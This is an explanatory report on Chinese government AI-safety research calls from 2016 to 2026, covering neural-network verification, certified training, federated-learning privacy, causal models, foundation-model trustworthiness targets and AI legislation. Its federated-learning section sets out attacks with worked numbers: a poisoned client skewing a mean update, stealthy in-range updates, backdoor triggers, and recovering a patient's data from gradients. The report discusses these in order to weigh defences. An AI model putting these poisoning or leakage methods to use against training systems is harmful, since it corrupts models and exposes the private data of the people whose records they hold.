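Where adversarial training works on the worst input that a search has found, certified training reduces an upper limit on the error, which the verifier computes for the whole range of inputs. For every training example:

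error on the worst input found ≤ true worst error ≤ verifier's upper limit

If the upper limit is low enough, the developers have a proof as well as a better model.

In the small network with changes of up to 0.3, certified training would adjust the network to raise the failed bound of −0.1. Changing the constant from −1 to −0.8 would raise the bound to 0.1, and simple intervals would then prove the network robust without splitting. But the same change adds 0.2 to the score of every other input, including those that should score below zero. Certified training can therefore reduce accuracy, and MOST did not set a minimum accuracy for the models in this task.

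### Hardware and the life cycle

A proof usually assumes exact arithmetic, but chips round their results. In 32-bit arithmetic, a computer that adds 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracts 100,000,000 gets 0, because rounding removes the 1. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on each. This is a good reason for verifying hardware and software jointly, which MOST wanted for AI systems whose failure could cause harm.

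The competition's organisers have faced the same problem. Ladner and colleagues explain that in earlier years a counterexample could exceed the permitted range by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and in principle both could count as correct. From 2026 the input must obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run it on a fixed version of a reference program. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still earns its points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues warn that results very close to the boundary may still change with the details of the computation.

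A proof also covers only one version of a model, so developers must repeat it when retraining changes the network's parameters. MOST therefore asked for safety assessment, robustness verification and performance assurance over a system's whole life cycle, and for a certification procedure. This added safety testing and certification, two items from the 2017 plan that MOST had left out in 2018.

### The targets

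Unlike the 2018 tasks, Task 2.1 came with numerical targets, but most of them describe the size of the work and few describe how well it must perform:

| Work | Minimum | What MOST did not specify |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verification and measurement of safety structure | Three common deep learning models and one common development framework, at a million parameters or more | How much inputs may change, how many proofs must succeed, how long they may take |
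| Defence and performance testing | Networks on the scale of a hundred million parameters, on mainstream large datasets, in near real time | Which attacks to use, what success rate to reach, what counts as near real time |
| Automated attack and defence | Three techniques | How effective they must be |
| Joint verification of hardware and software | Three hardware environments | Which hardware |
| Attack and defence platform | One platform for several kinds of simulated exercise | How to score an exercise |

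The team also had to produce a theoretical framework for large AI systems that defend themselves, but MOST gave no measure for assessing it. The three techniques were to involve automatic recognition of attacks and "swarm-intelligence robustness construction" (群体智能鲁棒性构造). MOST did not explain the latter term, which may refer to several models that check one another's answers.

The threshold for testing is a hundred times higher than the one for proof because they scale differently. A tester runs the network on chosen inputs. With 10,000 images and a 100-step attack on each, the computer must calculate a million gradients, and the time for each grows predictably, taking roughly a hundred times as long for a network a hundred times larger. A verifier has to cover every possible input in a range, and ten more uncertain ReLUs can multiply the number of cases by 1,024. The near-real-time requirement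 also reflects how long the methods take, since a system in use can screen an incoming image quickly but can seldom wait minutes for a proof.

The larger number therefore applies to the weaker guarantee, and even the proofs for models with a million parameters would hold only for the inputs the team had checked.

### What verification can handle in 2025 and 2026

The first VNN-COMP, the annual competition between neural network verification tools, took place in 2020, the same year as MOST's call. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. In 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, and the organisers set 3,618 problems, each with a network, a property to check and a time limit.

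The networks vary enormously:

| Use of the network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision detection | 13,000 | 5 |
| Image recognition with vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| Image recognition with 100 categories | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 |
| Image recognition with VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 |

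Researchers consider each network in this table a useful challenge, but the tools cannot necessarily solve every problem on it. Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as an open problem.

Even so, MOST's threshold of a million parameters looks reasonable. The image networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters come from the 2022 competition, two years after the call, and the tools now have 100 seconds to solve each problem that uses them. A project that ran for three to five years could plausibly have met the threshold.

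The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest lattice network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. VGGNet16 has 138 million, but in some of its problems only a single pixel can change. A team could meet MOST's target with similarly easy problems and achieve little, so an assessor would also need to know how much the input was allowed to change and what share of the proofs succeeded.

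The choice of model matters just as much. Transformers, the type of network behind today's large language models, are harder to verify than simpler networks. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the vision transformer problems, deliberately made its models small and shallow. These models correctly label only about 60% of ordinary test images from ten categories, and the problems allow an attacker to change each pixel by no more than 1/255 of its range. MOST did not name the "common" models in Task 2.1, so a team that chose three kinds of image classifier in 2020 could meet the target without verifying a transformer.

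Proof is still far from covering large language models, which have billions of parameters, compared with about 4,000 in the competition's sentence classifier. For bigger networks, two tools from Vanderbilt University offer a guarantee that holds with a stated probability. This is stronger than a list of failed attacks but weaker than a proof. MOST mentions only proof and testing in its targets, so it is unclear whether such a guarantee would meet them.

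Building a verifier has become much easier. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to create vibecheck in two months, and it took second place in the 2026 competition. Independent checks on verifiers have therefore become more important, because a mistake in a verifier can produce a false proof. A user can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. The competition therefore gives a tool 10 points for a correct result and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

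### What changed after the January 2020 draft

After the draft, MOST moved the task from basic theory to key technologies, which changed both the funding rules and the kind of team that could win. In the final call, most of the remaining basic theory tasks allowed up to four projects with no more than two organisations in each, while Task 2.1 allowed one or two projects with up to ten organisations in each. Under the basic theory terms, four pairs of laboratories could have tried different approaches to proof without needing a partner that could contribute money.

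The task's title changed in the same direction. In MOST's January draft, the title included "basic theory" and "verification model". In the final call, MOST dropped "basic" and replaced "model" with "platform".

The research content is almost the same in both versions, except that MOST added the certification procedure at the end. It made more changes to the targets:

- The final version requires support for a common development framework, which the draft did not mention.
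- The platform for attack and defence exercises is new. The draft had a platform for defence and performance verification instead, which became a requirement for testing.
- MOST removed its examples of hardware, which were FPGAs (chips that engineers can rewire after manufacture), GPUs and ARM processors. Three models of GPU might therefore satisfy the final version, although they would test much less than three different kinds of chip.

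When MOST revised the targets, it added more products for the team to deliver. It kept the thresholds of a million and a hundred million parameters, and it did not add a success rate or a limit on input changes.

Elsewhere in the call, MOST added protection against privacy leaks to a task on industrial knowledge, and added informed consent to a task on monitoring hospital patients.

### Shared driving and unmanned swarms

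Two other key-technology tasks had safety or trust among their stated goals. In Task 2.3, "safe and trustworthy human-machine shared driving", a driver and a computer control the car at the same time. Researchers had to model the driver's state and intentions, make the car's decisions explainable, and evaluate joint decisions as they happen.

MOST asked the team to propose and verify several measures, including how accurately the car predicts the driver's intentions and how quickly it can reassign control and work out a fail-safe response in an emergency. It set no threshold for any of them, so a system that responds in a tenth of a second and one that takes a full second could both meet the target. At 108 kilometres an hour, the car would travel 3 metres in the first case and 30 metres in the second.

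The only numerical performance requirement was that drivers rate the system's predictability and their own satisfaction at least 8 out of 10. Predictability matters because a driver who is surprised by the car may steer against it, but drivers can be very satisfied with a system that has rare, severe failures. The team also had to build two simulation platforms and a cloud learning platform, which would let it study emergencies without endangering anyone.

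The draft included an analysis of conflicts between driver and machine, such as when one steers left and the other right. MOST dropped this from the final call. The evaluation of joint decisions might still cover such conflicts, but the task no longer requires a study of their causes.

Task 2.4 concerned swarms of unmanned machines for disaster rescue, environmental monitoring, logistics and emergencies. MOST wanted planning and control methods that were guidable, trustworthy and able to evolve. The system had to support at least 100 machines, let them join or leave during a mission, and cope with strong interference and changing communication links.

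MOST made this part more demanding in the final version than in the draft, raising the number of kinds of machine in the trial from two to three and adding at least three safety tests of how the swarm cooperates. It did not describe the tests, which could cover a lost radio link, a faulty sensor, or a machine that an attacker has captured and sent back to the swarm. A captured machine is a particular danger in a system that lets machines join freely.

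Evolution also makes a swarm harder to trust, because a swarm that keeps learning after its safety tests may stop behaving as it did when it passed them. MOST included a remedy, assessment over the whole life cycle, in Task 2.1 but not in Task 2.4.

### Who carried out the work

No public list matches projects to these three tasks. The evidence suggests that Zhejiang University won Task 2.1, either alone or as one of two winners.

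Zhejiang University reports, in a profile of its cybersecurity team under Ren Kui, that it carried out MOST's first major research project on AI security. Task 2.1 fits that description well. The university also lists Wang Zhibo, a professor on the team, as leader of a sub-project in the AI major project. In a later version of the profile, it credits Ren's colleague Qin Zhan with a sub-project in an Innovation 2030 major project. It gives no task number for any of this work.

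The team's best-known product is AIcert, a platform for assessing AI security. *AI Security Assessment Platform AIcert from our laboratory has won the Excellent Case Award* (Zhejiang University, 2024) lists the AI major project first among the programmes that supported AIcert. The platform examines an AI system's data, models, algorithms, software frameworks and overall operation, and rates it on six dimensions, including robustness and explainability. It also uses "swarm intelligence" to strengthen a system's defences, an unusual idea that appears in MOST's target too.

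In *喜讯!区块链研究院获批立项杭州市重点科研计划项目*, the Binjiang Institute of Blockchain and Data Security (2024), a Hangzhou research institute that works with the university, describes AIcert as a combination of theoretical verification, secure development and multi-dimensional analysis, and lists measuring framework security among its functions. All of these also have counterparts in Task 2.1. Together, the similarities make a strong circumstantial case for a link, but several other programmes also supported AIcert, so it would be wrong to attribute everything it does to this task.

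The team has since applied AIcert to large language models. By July 2024 it had assessed 35 open-source models, checking the security of the models and their training data, the content they generate, and whether they refuse improper requests. The team and a national standards institute published what the university calls the first security ranking of large models. This work is useful, but it is evaluation, not formal proof. A month later, the Binjiang institute announced a new city-funded project under Ren, saying that China lacked automated ways to test the safety of large models.

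Zhejiang University also reports that Qin's research has been used at China Southern Power Grid, Alibaba and Huawei, and in the Hangzhou City Brain, a city management system. The university credits these uses to a group of projects, so it is unclear how much the Innovation 2030 sub-project contributed.

Another possible lead is grant 2020AAA0107700. It funded *针对深度学习模型的对抗性攻击与防御*, a survey of adversarial attacks and defences in deep learning by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2021) at Wuhan University, Xi'an Jiaotong University and Tsinghua University. They credit the National Key R&D Program, but the letters "AAA" usually mark grants from the AI major project. The subject and year fit Task 2.1, and the three universities could easily belong to one consortium of up to ten members. But no public document connects the grant number to the task or to Zhejiang University, so the survey could also come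 from a second project or a different task.

The record includes neither the project's launch date nor its final assessment. If the project began in early 2021, it would have ended between early 2024 and early 2026, so the assessment should by now be complete or close to it. The AIcert award is not a substitute for that assessment, because the China Electronics Society gave it to eight entries that year for their practical value. Zhejiang University has also not published the size of the networks it verified, the share of proofs that succeeded or the hardware it used.

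VNN-COMP could have provided some of this information, because its organisers run every tool on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. But none of the 11 teams in 2026 listed an institution in mainland China.

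## 2021 and 2022: privacy, trustworthy foundation models and law

MOST spread work on safety over several tasks in its 2021 and 2022 calls and did not repeat the 2020 verification task. The main safety task in 2021 was Task 2.6, on training models with private data held on up to a million devices. Another task, on causal reasoning, aimed partly to make models safer. In 2022 MOST asked for research on laws to make AI trustworthy and for more trustworthy foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many uses.

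MOST (科技部) budgeted 534 million yuan for 21 tasks in its *2021年度项目申报指南* and 472 million for 16 tasks a year later. That averages about 25 million yuan per task in 2021 and 30 million in 2022, but MOST published a separate budget for only one task, a 2022 competition for young scientists.

### Training on data that stays where it is

Task 2.6 was titled "machine learning technology under data security and privacy protection" (数据安全与隐私保护下的机器学习技术). MOST wanted models that learn jointly across devices and settings. The best-known way to do this is federated learning, which Google proposed in 2016. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) recommends it because most industries hold their data in "isolated islands" and demands for privacy are growing.

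In federated learning, a server sends the current model to its clients, which may be phones, banks or hospitals. Each client trains the model on its own records and returns only an update, meaning the change it would make to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more records, and begins another round. If client *k* has *nₖ* records and sends the update *uₖ*, the new parameters are

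*w*(new) = *w*(old) + (*n*₁*u*₁ + *n*₂*u*₂ + … + *nₖuₖ*) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *nₖ*)

Yang and colleagues describe three versions of federated learning. In horizontal federated learning, clients hold the same kind of information about different people, as phones usually do. In the vertical version, they hold different information about the same people, as a bank and a shop with shared customers do. Federated transfer learning is for clients with little overlap in either the people or the kind of information. MOST's task covers at least the horizontal and transfer versions, because it includes training across devices and transfer between fields.

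The records stay with the client, but an update can still reveal them. Suppose a model calculates a score *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* from a patient's age *x*₁ and blood pressure *x*₂, and a client trains it on one patient, aged 52 with a pressure of 140. If training minimises half the squared error and the score is 0.5 too high, the gradients for *w*₁, *w*₂ and *b* are 26, 70 and 0.5. The server can divide the first two by the third to recover 52 and 140 exactly. Training on many records at once or using a more complicated network makes recovery harder but does not rule it out.

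### Encryption and noise

*Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (机器学习的隐私保护研究综述, 2020) divides privacy defences into encryption and perturbation (adding noise). The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) asked for both in Task 2.6.

Homomorphic encryption allows a server to calculate with numbers it cannot read. A toy version replaces each number *m* with 2ᵐ. A client with the number 3 sends 8, and a client with the number 5 sends 32. The server multiplies them to get 256, which is 2⁸, so the sum of the original numbers is 8. Anyone can undo this code. A real scheme such as Paillier's uses numbers hundreds of digits long and mixes in randomness, so that only someone with the key, which the server must not have, can read the result.

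Paillier's scheme is an example of what MOST called "semi-homomorphic" encryption (半同态加密), which supports only some operations on encrypted numbers. Paillier's scheme can add them, which is enough for averaging. Fully homomorphic encryption can also multiply them, and so can in principle do any calculation, but it is much slower.

Even the simpler scheme turns a 4-byte parameter into 512 bytes with a common key length. For a model with a million parameters, each client's update would grow from 4 megabytes to 512, and a million clients would send 512 terabytes in every round. Packing 32 parameters into each encrypted number would reduce this to 16 terabytes, still four times the unencrypted amount. MOST therefore had good reason to include faster computation and communication in a task on privacy.

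Secure multi-party computation can use fewer computing resources. For example, two clients with updates of 3 and 5 might secretly agree on the number 17. One adds it and the other subtracts it, so the server receives 20 and −12, which reveal only that the sum is 8. But if one client loses its connection, the other's 17 stays in the total. Phones often disconnect, so a system for phones needs a way to remove these leftover numbers.

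MOST may not have meant this method. It used the term "multi-party trusted computing" (多方可信计算) instead of the standard Chinese name for secure multi-party computation (安全多方计算). MOST's term could also refer to calculations inside protected hardware.

Encryption hides each update from the server, but the finished model may still reveal something about the people whose records trained it. Differential privacy limits this. A training method *M* is differentially private at level ε if, for any two groups of clients *D* and *D*′ that differ by one member, and any set of results *S*,

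P(*M*(*D*) is in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) is in *S*)

Here ε measures the loss of privacy. When ε is 1, one client's participation can make a result at most about 2.7 times as likely. For a single parameter, the server could restrict every update to between −1 and 1 and add noise to the sum, typically of about 1.4 at this privacy level. That noise would shift the average by about 0.14 with ten clients and about 0.0000014 with a million, so protecting privacy reduces accuracy much less in a very large system.

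The total privacy loss is higher in practice, because a model has many parameters and trains over many rounds. MOST did not set a maximum for ε, so a team could truthfully report differential privacy with an ε of 20. That would protect almost nobody, because it would allow one person's data to make a result up to 485 million times as likely.

### One poisoned client in ten

*From Distributed Machine Learning To Federated Learning* (2020) warns that federated learning is also open to attack, because the server has to accept updates from clients it does not control. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2020) list poisoning, adversarial and privacy attacks in their survey of threats to machine learning, *机器学习的安全问题及隐私保护*. Unlike an adversarial example, poisoning damages a model during training. The attacker can corrupt the training records or, in federated learning, send a false update. MOST wanted Task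 2.6 to cover detecting and defending against data poisoning, adversarial examples and network attacks.

Suppose ten clients are training a model with one parameter. Nine send an update of 1, and an attacker sends −41. The mean is

(9 × 1 − 41) / 10 = −3.2

The parameter therefore moves in the wrong direction, more than three times as far as the honest clients' updates would have moved it in the right one. The median of the ten updates is still 1. An attacker who knows the other updates can make the mean any value *t* by sending 10*t* − 9.

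The median works here with up to four attackers. If there are five, half the updates are −41 and the median falls to −20. The median also has a drawback when there is no attack. A hospital that treats a rare disease might send a very different update because its data is unusual, and the median would ignore it.

Attackers can also avoid extreme values. If honest participants' updates range from 0.5 to 1.5, an update of 0.5 looks normal, and attackers who keep sending such updates can gradually shift the model in the direction they want. They may also plant a backdoor, which makes the model fail only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a road sign. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless they include the trigger.

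Defences against poisoning can conflict with privacy. If encryption lets the server see only the sum of the ten updates, −32, the server cannot calculate their median. Clients can still prove cryptographically that their updates lie within a limit, without revealing the updates. If the limit is 2 in either direction, the lowest update the attacker can send is −2, which makes the mean 0.7. Differential privacy also restricts the size of updates, and as a side effect this limits the attacker in the same way, provided that clients cannot evade the restriction.

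The server could also group the clients and see only each group's sum. With five pairs, the averages would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and −20, and their median would be 1. However, each client's update would be combined with only one other. Larger groups give more privacy but less protection from attackers. If the server divides a million devices into 1,000 groups of 1,000, then 500 attackers, just 0.05% of the devices, can control the median if each is in a different group. If the server could see every update, the median would withstand almost half a million attackers.

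MOST asked for joint training that is private, secure and robust, but did not mention this conflict or say which property should come first.

### The targets for a million devices

The team had to support privacy methods in at least four mainstream open-source frameworks, including Baidu's PaddlePaddle and Huawei's MindSpore. It also had to improve algorithms and communication for services that span at least two settings, and build a system of attacks and defences. The algorithms and communication had to be efficient enough to "meet practical needs" (满足实际需求) at a scale of a million devices, and the team had to demonstrate them in use.

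As in the verification task, most of the numbers measure size. On safety, MOST asked only for "good" resistance to attack (良好抗攻击能力), without specifying the attacks, the share of hostile clients or the acceptable loss of accuracy. For similar work, the draft of a cybersecurity call, *“十四五”国家重点研发计划“网络空间安全治理”重点专项2022年度项目申报指南*, set more precise targets, requiring teams to detect over 98% of attacks and lose no more than 5% in accuracy.

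The million-device figure is also ambiguous. In federated learning, the server usually picks a small sample of clients for each round, so a million phones might be registered while only a thousand train at once. Most of the testing could run in simulation, although the demand for a demonstration suggests that MOST expected some real use.

Two other tasks in the 2021 call involved federated learning. In Task 2.8, MOST wanted a distributed learning system that could scale to between several hundred thousand and a million nodes and run on at least three kinds of Chinese AI chip. MOST also required the team to publish a benchmark, but did not require the benchmark to include attacks. In Task 4.1, on interviewing people during outbreaks such as Covid-19, researchers were to protect the data with federated learning and blockchain. The targets for this task include 98% accuracy in collecting information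 and six months of use at a provincial disease control centre, but none of them concern privacy.

Matching funds were probably easier to find for Task 2.6 than for the verification task, because a bank or phone maker can profit from data it could not otherwise use.

### Causal models

In Task 1.1 of 2021, MOST asked researchers to make models safer, more robust and more explainable by finding causal relationships in data, using them in decisions, and removing false associations from what a model learns.

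Suppose a model looks for lung disease in X-rays, and signs in the lung give the right answer 90% of the time. The hospital that supplies the training images usually scans its sickest patients with a portable machine, which leaves a mark on the image, and the mark agrees with the diagnosis 95% of the time. If the model has to choose between the two, it will do better in training by relying on the mark. At another hospital, where every image has the mark and half the patients are ill, that model would be right only 50% of the time, while a model that relies on the lung would still be right 90% of the time.

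Causal reasoning matters even more when a model recommends an action. Imagine a drug that doctors give mostly to severe cases, with half of all patients in each group:

| | Severe cases | Mild cases |
|---|---|---|
| Receive the drug | 80% | 20% |
| Recover with the drug | 50% | 90% |
| Recover without it | 40% | 80% |

The drug helps in both groups. Yet overall, 58% of patients who receive it recover, compared with 72% of those who do not, because the patients who receive it are sicker to begin with. A model that learned only from the overall figures would advise against the drug. A causal model asks what would happen if everyone received it, written as *do*(drug), and averages over severity *z*:

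P(recovery | *do*(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, *z*) P(*z*) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%

The same calculation without the drug gives 60%, so the model now recommends the drug. MOST also wanted counterfactual reasoning, which concerns individual cases, such as whether a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered without it. This is harder because nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient.

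The calculation works only if researchers know that severity affects both the treatment and the outcome. MOST wanted methods that discover such relationships from "cross-media" data, such as text, images and sound. But the correlations in the data can be the same whether A causes B and B causes C, or C causes B and B causes A. With images, the algorithm must also first identify which groups of pixels represent something that could be a cause.

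Causal models also protect better against accidental changes in the data than against deliberate attacks. A new scanner's mark will not change the output of a model that relies only on the lung, but an attacker can still alter the pixels that show the lung.

MOST wanted the teams to reduce their models' dependence on the assumption that training data and new data come from the same source. An assessor could check this by comparing accuracy in the two hospitals, but MOST did not specify how small the difference should be. The targets for Task 1.2, on models that keep learning, did require learning methods to be "robust, reliable and verifiable" (鲁棒可靠和可验证), but MOST did not say how to verify them.

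### Foundation models and a 20% rise in trustworthiness

MOST issued the 2022 call on 12 August, less than four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It requested new foundation model designs and training methods in Task 3.3, along with models that handle several languages and kinds of media, and ways to compress large models. It also wanted models to be much more trustworthy, with a "cognitive architecture" (认知架构), a structure for representing knowledge and reasoning with it, making them explainable. For example, a medical model connected to a database of drug interactions could show a doctor which entry led to its warning. MOST did not mention harmful content, privacy or attacks in this task.

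MOST planned to fund up to eight projects for one year each and then continue funding the best. Teams had to release their work under a permissive open-source licence and test it on a platform that the AI major project would designate, using public standards and a common plan. The test results would count heavily in the final assessment and in decisions on further funding. No other safety or trustworthiness task in these two calls tied funding so directly to common tests.

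The targets included training models with over 100 billion parameters, running on a thousand computing nodes with Chinese chips, and leading the world on recognised benchmarks. MOST also required that adding knowledge to a foundation model raise its trustworthiness by 20% and that the increase pass a significance test (基础模型加入知识后可信性提升20%，并通过显著性检验).

The last target means little without a measure of trustworthiness. Even if everyone agreed to use the share of correct answers, the 20% could mean three different things:

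| Interpretation | Correct answers before | Correct answers required |
|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer errors | 60% | 68% |
| 20% more correct answers | 60% | 72% |
| A rise of 20 percentage points | 60% | 80% |

A model that already answered 90% correctly could meet only the first of these, because the others would require 108% and 110%.

Trustworthiness may also involve more than correct answers. Cheng and Peng (2023), in *Research on the Construction of Trusted AI Standards System*, take it to require explainability, freedom from discrimination and data security, which have no common unit. Suppose adding knowledge raises correct answers from 60% to 72%, but the share of answers that survive an attack falls from 50% to 40%. Trustworthiness would then have risen by 20% on one measure and fallen by 20% on the other, and a team that could choose its measure would naturally report the rise.

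The significance test helps rule out chance as the explanation for a difference, but it cannot show that the team measured the right thing. Its result also depends on the number of questions. If a model answers 60% of 100 questions correctly before the change and 72% of another 100 afterwards, the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 questions each time, even a rise from 60% to 61% is significant. And if a team tries 20 independent measures on an unchanged model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant.

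The common tests could have solved the problem if their standards defined trustworthiness, but MOST did not include those standards in the call. China's market regulator and standards administration (国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会) did not publish a national standard for testing large models, *人工智能 大模型 第2部分*, until February 2025. It groups its indicators under understanding and generation, with no separate group for trustworthiness.

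Teams could also avoid the target entirely. In the notice for the 2021 call, MOST had required proposals to cover every target of a task, but for Task 3.3 it let applicants choose some of the research content and the corresponding targets. All eight projects could therefore have worked on training, compression and chips instead.

MOST added the 20% target in August. In the May draft, it asked for more explainable and trustworthy models in the research content but set no target for trustworthiness. It wanted training to become at least 100 times more efficient, but dropped that requirement from the final version. The draft also did not mention the one-year projects, the open-source licences or the common tests.

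### Users' trust and young scientists

MOST made a similar change to Task 3.1, on cooperation between people and machines in settings such as self-driving cars. The May draft required the system to be over 80% accurate in predicting how a complex situation would develop and over 70% accurate in predicting people's intentions. In August, MOST removed both thresholds and required users' trust in the system to rise by at least 20% and efficiency to rise by 20%.

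Trust is easier to measure than trustworthiness, since researchers can ask users or watch how often they follow the system's advice. But more trust can make people less safe. If a system is right 80% of the time and users accept 70% of its advice without being able to tell good advice from bad, they accept 14 wrong answers in every 100 cases. If a friendlier voice raises that to 84% of its advice, trust has risen by 20% and they accept about 17 wrong answers. A better target would be for users to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. MOST did ask this team to develop indicators for consistency, trustworthiness and accuracy, which might also have been useful for Task 3.3.

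Safety had a smaller place in Task 1.1 of 2022, the competition for young scientists. MOST named four bottlenecks in AI development: getting models to generalise, cooperate, evolve, and be "safe and trustworthy" (安全可信). It set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects, with no more than 5 million for each and no matching funds. Male leaders had to be under 38 and female leaders under 40, and two people from different disciplines could co-lead a project.

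Applicants could choose which part of the research content to work on and propose their own targets, so MOST might have funded eight projects with none on safety. But a young researcher with a new idea about safety did not need the industrial partner and large consortium that most safety work in the major project had required since 2020. The May draft described the same four bottlenecks and let applicants choose among them, but the limits on age and budget appeared only in August.

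### Research on law for trustworthy AI

Task 5.6, "research on building a legislative system for trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能立法制度建设研究), was the clearest attempt in these calls to carry out the legal part of the 2017 plan. MOST listed it among the innovative applications, alongside tasks on steelmaking and container ports. Its exemption from matching funds was sensible, because a proposed law cannot be sold to customers.

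MOST wanted researchers to find out whether existing laws still work when AI is involved and to draw up a "roadmap" for new ones. The task covered four areas of law:

- **Data.** The team was to design a system of data law suited to the development of AI.
- **Algorithms.** It was to study transparency, fairness, inclusiveness, controllability and accountability, propose legislation, and design a system for auditing and assessing algorithms.
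- **Product risk.** It was to propose laws on risk assessment and technical standards for sorting risks by type and level.
- **Industry.** It was to assess the legal environment for self-driving vehicles, medical AI and AI in the justice system, and propose laws that would help the industry grow.

An algorithm audit shows why this work needs lawyers as well as engineers. Suppose a bank has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 in the first group would repay a loan but only 30 in the second. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve the groups at different rates. If the law requires equal rates and the bank makes 90 loans, it must approve 45 people in each group, refusing 15 who would have repaid and lending to 15 who will not. An auditor can measure the errors and the approval rates, but the law has to establish which counts as fairness.

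MOST also required at least five experiments in "intelligent social governance" (智能社会治理实验), but did not describe them. An experiment might introduce an AI tool in some courts and compare them with others. The comparison could mislead, as in the drug example, because courts that volunteer may differ from the rest. Assigning the tool at random would help, but MOST did not require random assignment or even a comparison group, so simple demonstrations might have met the requirement.

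The targets became looser in some respects and stricter in others between May and August:

| Item | May draft | August final |
|---|---|---|
| Number and title | 5.5, "strategic research" | 5.6, "research" |
| System for assessing product risk | One | One, covering at least three kinds of risk |
| Plan for law as an academic subject | One | One, in use at three or more universities |
| Social experiments | 5 | At least 5 |
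| Documents | 5 policy recommendations, 2 legislative proposals, 2 technical standards, 2 research reports and 10 survey reports | At least 20 in total, including legislative proposals, standards and reports |
| Legal knowledge software | One platform | One platform that can search at least 5 countries and 10 topics |

The draft's list added up to 21 documents, so the total barely changed. But the draft required two legislative proposals and two technical standards, while the final version set no minimum for either. A team could now submit one proposal, one standard and 18 reports. Both versions required the team to examine how well at least ten existing legal institutions apply to AI and to assess the legal environment in at least two industries.

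None of these targets depends on whether lawmakers use the work, so the project could pass its final assessment without affecting the law. This is fair to the researchers, who cannot control the legislative agenda.

### The funded teams and the draft AI laws

It is unclear who won any of these five tasks, as no list of winners has come to light. MOST could have funded as many as 24 projects: four on causal reasoning, two on private learning, eight by young scientists, eight on foundation models and two on law. The results of the common tests for foundation models have not come to light either, though the tests should have produced them by early 2024 if the one-year projects began in early 2023. A law project that started at the same time would run until at least early 2026 and perhaps until 2028.

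MOST was supporting research on AI law at least two years before it published Task 5.6. Dalian University of Technology lists a sub-project on industry regulation and legal needs for AI (人工智能的行业规制与法律需求研究), led by Zhu Fangwei and funded through Tsinghua University under a MOST major programme. It was due to run from July 2020 to June 2023. The university gives the grant number as 2020AAA0105303, a format that usually indicates the AI major project. The sub-project's researchers would have been natural applicants for Task 5.6.

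Chinese scholars have since published complete drafts of an AI law, but there is no stated connection between these and Task 5.6. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), a translation organised by Concordia AI, credits a "major national condition" research project on AI ethics review in China at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences on its title page. The draft appeared in August 2023, a year after the call. Task 5.6 could have supported some of the same people, but the similar subject does not show that it did.

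By 2024 this model law had a second version, and scholars had written a competing draft. According to an editor's note to the journal forum *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), support for an AI law was the mainstream view among scholars, but they seriously disagreed over its purpose, structure and rules.

China still had no general AI law in December 2025, when Shi Jianzhong, vice president of China University of Political Science and Law, called for faster progress on AI legislation (MLex, *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking*, 2025). In *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (2026), Wang Yi of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences argues that China's AI rules remain scattered across separate branches of law, leaving both gaps and duplication. Wang proposes a dedicated law with trust as its central purpose and rules for trustworthy algorithms, data, participants and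 governance.

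## 2016 to 2025: AI security in the National Key R&D Program

The National Key R&D Program first included a task dedicated to AI security in 2021, a year after the AI major project did. MOST put the task in a special programme on cyberspace security, whose earlier calls had dealt with networks, data and devices. The AI tasks in that programme focus mainly on protecting models from theft, copying and tampering. The special programme also funded AI that monitors what people read and write online.

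### Cyberspace Security, 2016 to 2018

The special programme "Cyberspace Security" (网络空间安全) ran from 2016 to 2020. In the 2017 call, MOST (科技部) opened 14 tasks with 399 million yuan of central government funding. None was about securing AI. Task 5.3, on monitoring attacks across important industries, included AI as a defensive tool, in the form of "intelligent learning methods" for finding unknown attacks. Tasks 2.1 and 2.3 covered homomorphic encryption and differential privacy for cloud and mobile data. MOST later sought both techniques for machine learning.

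A year later the programme had six tasks and 153 million yuan, according to MOST's *“网络空间安全”重点专项2018年度项目申报指南* (2017). The tasks covered smart cities, industrial control systems, mobile data, video copyright, digital television and electronic invoices, and again none covered AI. The same call reports that MOST had funded eight projects for the eight tasks of 2016 and 14 for the 14 tasks of 2017. MOST could have funded two teams per task in 2017 but did not do so for any task.

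By then MOST had planned 49 tasks for the whole programme and opened 28 of them. No public call for the other 21 is known, so some of them may have concerned AI.

### The AI tasks from 2021

The successor programme, "Cyberspace Security Governance" (网络空间安全治理), belongs to the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. It has four directions: internet infrastructure; data; "public harms" and online content; and new technologies. Public harms (网络公害) include fraud, ransomware and spyware. The programme therefore aimed from the start both to protect AI and to control content.

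These are its tasks on the security of AI models, algorithms or training data:

| Year and number | Subject | Planned projects | Central money per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, 1.5 | AI security defence and assessment | 2, for young scientists | 3 million yuan |
| 2022, 1.1 | Data security in distributed learning | 1 or 2 | Not published |
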